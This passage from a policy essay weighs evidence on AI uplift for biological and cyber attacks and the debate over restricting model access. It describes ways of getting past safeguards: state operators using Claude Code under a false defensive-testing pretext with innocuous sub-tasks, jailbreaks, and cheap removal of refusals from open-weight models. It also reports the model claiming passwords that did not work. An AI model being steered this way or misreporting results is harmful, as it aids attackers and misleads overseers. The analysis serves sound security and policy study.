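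Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every input, put the chance at 0.15% a year without AI and about 1% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are medians of the simulations, so they are lower than the product of the central estimates. The summary on GovAI's website gives a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%, and about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The report gives the same two percentages as the median view of its reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, who put expected deaths at 2,000 without AI and 8,000 with it. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which makes their rough agreement weaker support for his estimates.

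The width of the ranges matters more than the choice between these versions. Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Someone whose estimate without AI is near the top of the first range already thinks the risk is higher than Righetti's central estimate with AI. He attributes most of the uncertainty to how many PhD biologists would ever want to do this and how bad the worst epidemics could be.

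He also estimated, from terrorist plots, surveys and studies of dieting, that about half of would-be attackers give up whenever the time required doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would reach three months and 4% would reach two years. An AI that helps only the most patient attackers would change little, because most people would quit before benefiting.

If AI could also help find viruses likely to spread, the yearly chance would rise only slightly further, to 1.3%. But expected deaths would reach 52,000, because Righetti assumes these viruses would be deadlier. His figures do not account for state weapons programmes, large terrorist groups, non-contagious agents such as anthrax, or any new safeguards.

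### What experts predicted in 2025

Other experts had estimated a similar risk without seeing his model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The institute then asked how that would change under 13 hypothetical findings about AI. If AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, the median rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

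In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. One was a rule keeping frontier models closed and protected against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

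The experts thought the two measures together would cancel 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. Some of that reduction may come from hindering attacks that don't involve AI, since checks on DNA orders would make those harder too. The estimate assumes that no comparable open-weight model is available.

The median expert assigned a lower risk to a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza than to one in which a model does well on a test, though the first sounds far more dangerous. Small differences between these forecasts probably mean little. Their agreement that risk would rise to several times the baseline is more informative.

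The experts were badly wrong about timing. Most expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test, and the institute thought AI had probably passed a second of its thresholds.

This means the literal condition for the 1.5% forecast has been met since early 2025. But a high score is only indirect evidence of what the experts feared, that people without training would become able to do the work. Researchers tested that directly a few months later.

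### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman, Righetti and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

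The participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks.

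The trial is weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the top of the trial's uncertainty range, people with AI would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the internet group, with a success rate of about 17%. That is roughly ten points above the internet group's rate, the same size of gain as in Righetti's scenario. Given the trial's results, such a gain is unlikely for mid-2025 models but not ruled out. The tasks were easier than Righetti's test, because the researchers supplied the materials and split the job into separate pieces.

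The people with AI did get further through the tasks. Of that group, 69% learned to keep cells alive, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they did it about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

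Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Most forecasters had expected AI to help beginners more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts made by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the outcome was known. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Experts, who had earlier underestimated how soon models would score well on tests, overestimated how much those models would help a beginner with lab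 work.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These forecasts include outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

The small revision makes sense if novices account for little of the present danger, as in Righetti's model. The forecasters' other answers fit this explanation. They said that a fivefold gain in a later trial, with 25% of people succeeding with AI and 5% without, would roughly double their estimate, from 0.3% to 0.7%. They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

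### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Whether those forecasts are too low depends on why the novices failed. The usual explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If that was the obstacle, a better chatbot would help only a little, but if the models gave bad advice, newer ones might help a great deal.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing any physical work. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked,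 and 12 of those succeeded.

That is a success rate of 41% among people with a workable plan, which is high for beginners, so many of the failures came from faulty planning. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice at this step and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 31 people with faulty plans might have failed at the bench anyway, as noted in the reanalysis, and the DNA task was only one of three. Still, these findings are a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial is repeated, and to doubt the forecast of 7%.

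The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, had seen a similar weakness. In December 2025, it reported that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). If newer models can do that, one of the gaps between test scores and laboratory results is closing.

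Some biologists think people have exaggerated the other gap as well. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate routine skills from expert judgment. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and weeks without one, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that misuse may need only the routine skills, and warn against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defence.

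The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or AI, which Hong and colleagues had not expected. But only one in fifteen finished the whole sequence, after as much as 156 hours in a well-equipped laboratory. Even if each step can be learned, most people may still fail to complete them all.

### Novices at a computer

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little experience of biology on eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Some participants had AI, while others had only the internet, and they could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts working without AI on three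 of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

The comparison with experts overstates how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The sample is also small, and ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work. But the main effect is too large for these problems to explain. Even at the low end of the uncertainty range, people with AI were 2.6 times as accurate as those without it.

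The models often did better alone than when novices used them, because the novices asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers. This suggests that uplift could grow without any improvement in the models, as people learn to use them or agents take over more of the work. Safeguards were not much of a hindrance, with nine in ten participants reporting little difficulty getting information that could be used for harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

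*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much AI helped, but few of their participants had any. If the review is right, trials with complete beginners leave out people whom AI would help more. In Righetti's model, just doubling PhDs' success rate would add as much risk as PhDs pose today, which is another reason to study trained people.

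### Cyberattacks

The gap between advice and action is much smaller in cyberattacks. A model that writes working attack code has already done part of the attack, and an agent can also run the code.

The clearest case of deliberate use is GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and broke the job into steps that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

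That 80% to 90% is AI's share of the labour, which is different from uplift. A skilled state group could probably have broken into some of these targets without AI, which mainly allowed it to make more attempts. If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff can attack five to ten times as many targets, provided nothing else limits them. AI can therefore multiply the first term of the uplift formula for cyberattacks even if the chance of success against each target stays the same.

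With biological attacks, unlike cyberattacks, AI mostly affects the chance of success, because each attempt still needs a person, a laboratory and months of work. AI affects the number of attempts only if it changes people's minds about trying. A trial that measures success per attempt is therefore a better guide to biological uplift than to cyber uplift.

The Hugging Face break-in was an accident, so it doesn't count as misuse. But it shows that AI can succeed at cyberattacks outside artificial tests, which removes one reason for thinking that the uplift it gives attackers must be small.

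### What developers concede and what investigators have found

AI companies classify their models by how dangerous they could be in the wrong hands, and in 2025 they judged the danger to be greater. Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the notable uplift it found contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI warned the same year that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats".

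These statements are about what a model might enable, and companies have good reason to act before they are certain. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier uplift trials often had only eight to ten participants. A company might still take a modest result seriously because, in the main scenario of Righetti's model, the added deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion a year. That would meet the definition of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

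Reports of real cases are few and hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases since the previous December in which people had used Claude for biological work with possible weapons applications. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports that all the users were researchers outside the United States and that Anthropic closed their accounts. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing the Guardian, reports that some got around the model's refusals. One group wanted to plan experiments on a dangerous bird flu virus. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, and Anthropic did not claim that these users meant harm.

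If any of them did, they were not novices. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London, told the Guardian that in such cases AI amplifies expertise that people already have. Researchers who can already do the work need far less help from AI than Hong and colleagues' beginners did, and we can learn little from a trial with undergraduates about how much AI would help these researchers.

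Two Indian investigations show how hard it is to tell how much AI added in a real case. In one, police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn about making the poison ricin. It remains unclear whether the answers contributed anything. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes the other, in which investigators said that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. To know what the chatbot added, investigators would have to know what he could have learned from the videos alone.

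Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. He said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred.

### Why high scores, a weak trial and few attacks fit together

A test, a trial and a count of attacks each measure a different stage between a model's answer and an attack. The virology test measures whether a model answers correctly when an expert has written the question. The laboratory trial measures whether a beginner can get that answer, recognise it and carry it out by hand. An attack also requires someone who wants to cause an epidemic, prefers a virus to simpler weapons, keeps the plan secret and persists for months. A large improvement in a model's test results can therefore lead to almost no increase in attacks.

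Most people have no motive to use a biological weapon. CSIS points out that even terrorist groups tend to be conservative about weapons, because a failed experiment costs them money, exposes their members and embarrasses them. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even if a chatbot makes a virus somewhat easier to produce, producing one is still much harder than carrying out a shooting.

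A real increase in such rare events would also be hard to detect. On Righetti's estimates, the chance of getting through five years without a lone-attacker epidemic is over 99% without AI, and would still be about 95% with an AI that had passed both his tests. Because these chances are so close, the lack of an attack so far is very weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk.

For the rarest and worst attacks, useful evidence has to come from trials of the earlier steps. Hong and colleagues' result is evidence against a large gain for beginners using the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about beginners using the models of late 2026, and weaker still about people with training. Cyberattacks happen often enough that investigators can learn from the attacks themselves, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but by then the attackers have already reached some of their targets.

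## How much time restricting access can buy

Before any attack happens, governments and developers can try to keep the models that would enable the worst attacks away from anyone likely to carry them out. Access restrictions range from a chatbot's refusals to export controls on chips. People who want the restrictions to last call this approach nonproliferation, after the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Whether they can last depends largely on how quickly the cost of giving a model a dangerous skill falls after the first model acquires it.

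### Why a dangerous skill gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two possible policy targets. A frontier target is the best model in existence at a given time, whatever it can do. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid. The best model costs more to train every year because developers keep using more computing power, but matching a level of capability that someone has already reached costs less every year. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

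Governments can therefore monitor the most advanced AI by concentrating on a few companies with enormous data centres. Stopping terrorists from using AI is harder, because a dangerous model stays dangerous even after better ones are released.

The cost of matching an existing model can quickly fall far below the cost of training the best one. As a hypothetical example, suppose the first model able to help with a certain attack costs $1 billion to train, and each year the cost of matching it falls tenfold while the cost of training the best model triples.

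| Years after the skill first appears | Cost of the best model | Cost of matching the first dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $3 billion | $100 million |
| 2 | $9 billion | $10 million |
| 3 | $27 billion | $1 million |

A terrorist group with $1 million would have to wait three years to train such a model. More generally, with a tenfold yearly fall,

wait in years = log₁₀(original cost ÷ budget).

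But the group doesn't have to train a model itself. It can download an equally capable one as soon as some developer can afford to train it and chooses to publish the weights. A company with $300 million to spend could afford to train one after about half a year. The group's wait therefore depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish, and its own budget hardly matters.

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it. She says developers and governments can lengthen it by delaying the wide release of a capability. She already values the current delay, in which leading companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting a dangerous capability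 earlier, for example by running uplift trials, so that defenders start work before any model has it. Toner thought the buffer for making known pathogens had already begun, because she considered OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices do this a clear enough forecast.

### The case for lasting restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists permanently. They argue that great powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but that terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, so it is safer to limit what they can do. Rival powers share an interest in this, just as they did in keeping nuclear material from terrorists.

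Their plan has three pillars. One is compute security, under which governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and that owners had scrapped the chips they reported as obsolete. A chip could also estimate its location by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if someone had smuggled it into the wrong country.

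Information security means protecting model weights from hackers and disloyal employees. AI security, which Toner calls AI safeguards, means stopping malicious customers from getting dangerous help from a model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI security to the way companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders and refuse those that match known pathogens.

They emphasize chips most because they are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few companies can make the best ones. They also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. From this they conclude that export controls on chips would substantially limit what rogue actors can do. They add that similar controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials have helped make catastrophes with weapons made from them rare.

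The correlation supports less than they claim. It shows that a developer with more computing power can usually build a better model, so it is good evidence about the frontier, but it does not show that a given level of skill will keep needing the same amount of computing power. In the table above, the best model always costs the most to train, yet the cost of training the dangerous one still falls a thousandfold in three years.

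### Why critics expect it to fail

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation, including that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she objects to the remedy. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become increasingly invasive and less effective.

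Nuclear controls could stay fairly narrow because nuclear bombs never got easier to make the way AI does. Toner thinks export controls can limit how many groups build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but cannot stop someone from setting up eight in a basement.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends entirely on one chokepoint. A single breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could undo it, and the damage would be worse if a government had relied on restriction and neglected other defences. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several lines of defence, which could reduce this dependence, but one open release of a dangerous model gets past most of them at once. Anyone can then download the weights without having to steal them, users can remove the safeguards, and running the model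 takes far fewer chips than training it did.

The other half of Kapoor and Narayanan's objection concerns government power. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Serious nonproliferation would probably do all three. Governments would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps limit who could use even the models that companies keep on their own servers. These powers would have to grow as the technology improved, and people who gained control of them could misuse them. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop, and whether they would control the movement of AI researchers between countries.

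Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that a barrier can save lives without stopping everyone. If would-be biological attackers give up as readily as Righetti estimated, even a modest obstacle might deter many of them. This argument is strongest while no capable open-weight model exists, because attackers could easily download one.

Chips also matter after training. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running hundreds of agents at once takes a lot of hardware. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which used roughly 700 agents, would be hard to run on home hardware. Chip controls could therefore limit the scale of a cyberattack even when the attacker has the model. They would do little to stop someone who only needs answers to questions about growing a virus.

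Export controls might also slow down the developers who publish their models. In the invented example, halving the publishing company's budget adds about three and a half months to the attacker's wait. Halving it again adds only the same amount, so the controls have to get much tighter to keep adding time. The delay is still useful if defenders can use the extra months.

The most serious reply is that resilience may fail too. Toner admits that her strategy might not prevent a catastrophe if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together. She also worries that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Anyone who thinks resilience is likely to fail has a reason to want more restriction, but restriction would not help against such a technique because the models would already be out.

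### Where the two sides agree

The two camps are closer on policy than their slogans suggest. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they consider export controls on chips a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. They also think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Toner even likes several of the chip proposals from Hendrycks and colleagues when the aim is to limit who can train frontier models or verify an agreement with China.

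Toner has also found that many people who call for nonproliferation want something milder when she presses them, partly because misuse is a proxy for their other worries. They want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start. She has few objections to these goals, but it seems to her that Hendrycks and colleagues want permanent nonproliferation.

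A rule based on this common ground might delay open release by one year for any model that showed dangerous skills in testing, and then expire for models at that level. This would answer Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where the restrictions stop, and force everyone to say how they intended to use the year.

Supporters and critics of restricting access still disagree about what happens when a delay ends. People who expect defences to be ready by then can treat restriction as temporary, but those who think some attacks will remain impossible to defend against have to keep extending it, and Toner's objection gets stronger each time they do.

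### How far behind the open models are

The delay today is short. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is at most a few months, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that open models "pretty reliably stay about six months behind".

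These figures agree well, but they measure only indirectly how long a particular danger stays contained, because an overall figure combines many abilities. An open-weight model could match the best closed model from a few months earlier at mathematics and general reasoning but be much weaker in virology, especially if its developer had removed hazardous biology from the training data. The gap for biological weapons might therefore be longer than four months, or shorter if the developer had trained heavily on scientific papers.

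The British figure comes from hacking tasks, so it is better evidence about hacking but no evidence about biology. Even for hacking, succeeding on a test is different from breaking into a well-defended company unnoticed.

All these estimates also describe the past behaviour of a few developers. The gap would widen quickly if the companies that publish the strongest open models stopped doing so, and one unusually good open release could nearly close it.

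The start of the buffer is also uncertain. Developers often have a model for some time before they release it, so a company that warned the public about its internal tests could give defenders more time than the published gap. The buffer could end early if a thief stole the weights or a user found a way around the safeguards.

Casper used the six-month gap to forecast that an open-weight model would match the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Anthropic released the public version of Mythos 5 in early June, so the British range would put an equivalent open model between early October and early January. Casper thought these models were already far better than people at finding software flaws and at persistent attacks. He expected the wide release of that ability to be a shock, though perhaps a temporary one.

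### What defenders can finish in six months

The value of a six-month buffer depends on the defence. In the following example, a frontier model acquires a dangerous skill, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. The time each defence takes is assumed for illustration. The other columns show how many months people would be exposed before the defence was ready, and how that would change if the open model were delayed by six more months, if the skill were forecast a year before it appeared, or both.

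| Defence | Time needed | Exposed with no extra time | With a six-month delay | With a forecast a year ahead | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-run company fixes a software flaw | 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospitals replace or repair old systems | 18 months | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A legislature passes a DNA screening law and officials enforce it | 24 months | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| A country builds new vaccine capacity | 48 months | 42 | 36 | 30 | 24 |

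The company can repair a single flaw with months to spare, but if an AI found a thousand at once, some repairs would have to wait. The hospitals and the legislature need more time than the buffer gives them, so extra months could determine whether they are ready. The vaccine factory will be late even in the best case, leaving the country to rely on other defences for two years.

A forecast made a year ahead gives twice as much time to prepare as a six-month delay, and it doesn't require anyone to give up access to a model. But a forecast helps only if it is right and people act on it, while a delay helps even if nobody predicted the capability. Forecasts have a poor record so far. A government that had planned around the dates biosecurity experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 would have started years late.

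Delaying access can be worthwhile even if the delay ends before the defence is ready, for instance when the vaccine factory is still years away. On Righetti's median estimates, an AI that passed both of his tests would raise expected deaths from lone attackers by about 12,000 a year. If a restriction kept such a model from every would-be attacker for six more months, it would save about 6,000 lives on average. His estimates are very uncertain, and a restriction that kept out only some attackers would save fewer lives.

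Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments will restrict access instead of doing the harder work of preparing defences. If a legislature responds to a six-month delay by starting to draft its law six months later, the delay gives it no extra time to prepare that law, because the spread of the capability and the law both come six months later.

### The order to suspend two Anthropic models

The US government tried restricting access in June 2026. In the second week of that month, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most advanced model, Mythos 5, which it had made available only to a limited group. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8.

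Within days, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The letter required the company to get permission before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model, wherever that person was. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

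The order surprised many people, but the Forecasting Research Institute had just asked its expert panel when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. That survey closed two days before the letter.

The government was worried about a jailbreak. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Amazon had found what the government considered a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would give users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. It also complained that it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which it did not think justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). Two days before the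 letter, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks, but it said this order did not follow the principles of fair, fact-based regulation.

The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable 5. Anthropic pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. According to Gold, the risks that the government and Anthropic addressed in Mythos 5 were not disclosed, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much safer the model became.

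Hendrycks and colleagues could find some encouragement here. A government cut off users around the world from a closed model almost at once, and used the threat of a longer ban to get commitments from the developer. No government could have done the same with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

But the order gained at most 18 days, or a tenth of a six-month buffer. If Anthropic was right that other models had similar weaknesses, the order may have barely hindered attackers. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important software lost access to it for two weeks. It was also strange to exclude people by nationality. On paper, the order barred a French engineer at Anthropic but let an American extremist use Fable 5.

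The episode fits Kapoor and Narayanan's description of an extraordinary intervention. The government acted because of what someone might do with the model, it used a private letter rather than a law, and the burden fell on a company and its customers. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the episode raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all. The controls ended quickly, which counts against the fear that such powers only grow, but their influence spread beyond Anthropic. In the same month, OpenAI complied with a request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the government, but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

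### Which releases could enable an attack

The directive concerned a closed model with a suspected weakness in its safeguards. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) considers how much difference such weaknesses could make. The paper, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026, imagines that a major terrorist attack has already happened, using AI together with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. It then works backwards to the likely causes, examining how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

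Casper's group counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He told the Harvard Gazette that the group took these thresholds from the definitions of a critical incident or risk in some AI laws. A cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without hurting anyone, so the first major attack might look quite different from the pandemic that many people fear.

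Casper predicted that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model can leave hazardous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, and ban accounts. State-of-the-art refusal training can take over a million hours of processor time. Casper thought these measures together made a model very secure, though not perfectly so.

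Open-weight models are much harder to protect. Casper said someone could remove a model's safeguards, or improve its harmful skills, for hundreds or at most a few thousand dollars. Many attackers wouldn't need to, because other people upload altered versions. He said anyone searching Hugging Face could find 15,000 models that users had trained not to refuse. Most may be too weak to help with a major attack, so the number is a poor measure of the danger, but it does show that refusals built into an open model are unlikely to last long.

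A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall weights that have been published. Distributors can refuse to host altered versions, although people could still share the files elsewhere.

Terrorists have also found closed models useful. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Antonia Juelich (2026), who is also one of Casper's co-authors, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. She found that the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, learn to operate captured weapons and study failed attacks. One former commander told her that AI provides accuracy in work where trial and error can kill.

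The interviews cannot show how much Boko Haram would have achieved without AI, and Juelich writes that these uses have not reached the level of a mass-casualty catastrophe. But the group didn't have to wait for an open-weight copy, so there may be no buffer for more ordinary violence. She also cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

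That finding is hard to reconcile with Casper's confidence in the best safeguards. One possible explanation is that developers pay less attention to conventional bombs than to biological, chemical and cyber threats. Another is that few of them use every available protection on the models they sell to the public.

The difficulty makes his prediction hard to test fairly. If terrorists carry out a major attack with a closed model, its safeguards will look poor in hindsight, so almost any such attack could seem to confirm his prediction. A fair test would require someone to decide beforehand which closed models count as well protected. An attack using one of those models would then show that he was wrong.

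## When preparation is worth starting early

Some defences take years to build, longer than any restriction on AI models is likely to last. People have to start on them before they know exactly what the danger will be, so they may prepare for the wrong thing.

### The case for waiting

Karnofsky once gave a lot of weight to the argument that transformative AI would use methods very different from those available at the time, so earlier technical work would probably be irrelevant. By 2016 he had changed his mind, partly because the argument is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that some technical problems were worth working on however long transformative AI took to arrive.

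He was writing about research to prevent accidents, but the objection applies at least as well to plans against misuse. Someone writing rules against terrorists' use of AI in 2016 would have been thinking of programs that played Atari games. Those rules would probably not have covered the questions that matter now, such as whether to publish the weights of a language model that can write attack code.

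Two years before Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord worked out a more general version of the problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He wrote that "we are nearsighted with respect to time". Someone who spends a decade making AI safer might learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

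Other kinds of work gain value from an early start. A group heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course early. People who train early can use their skills for longer. Early recruits can recruit others, and Ord guessed that one hour of building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some projects, such as building a skyscraper, have stages that must be done in order, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

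Ord thought that early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as specific research done later. On his rough numbers, an hour spent building the field in 2014 was worth over a hundred times as much as an hour of specific research that year. But he assumed there was plenty of time. In the survey he relied on, the median AI researcher expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and Ord concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. The difficulty of foreseeing distant problems is a much weaker reason to put off work on dangers that are already appearing, such as agents that can break into companies.

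### Steering a technology before anyone understands it

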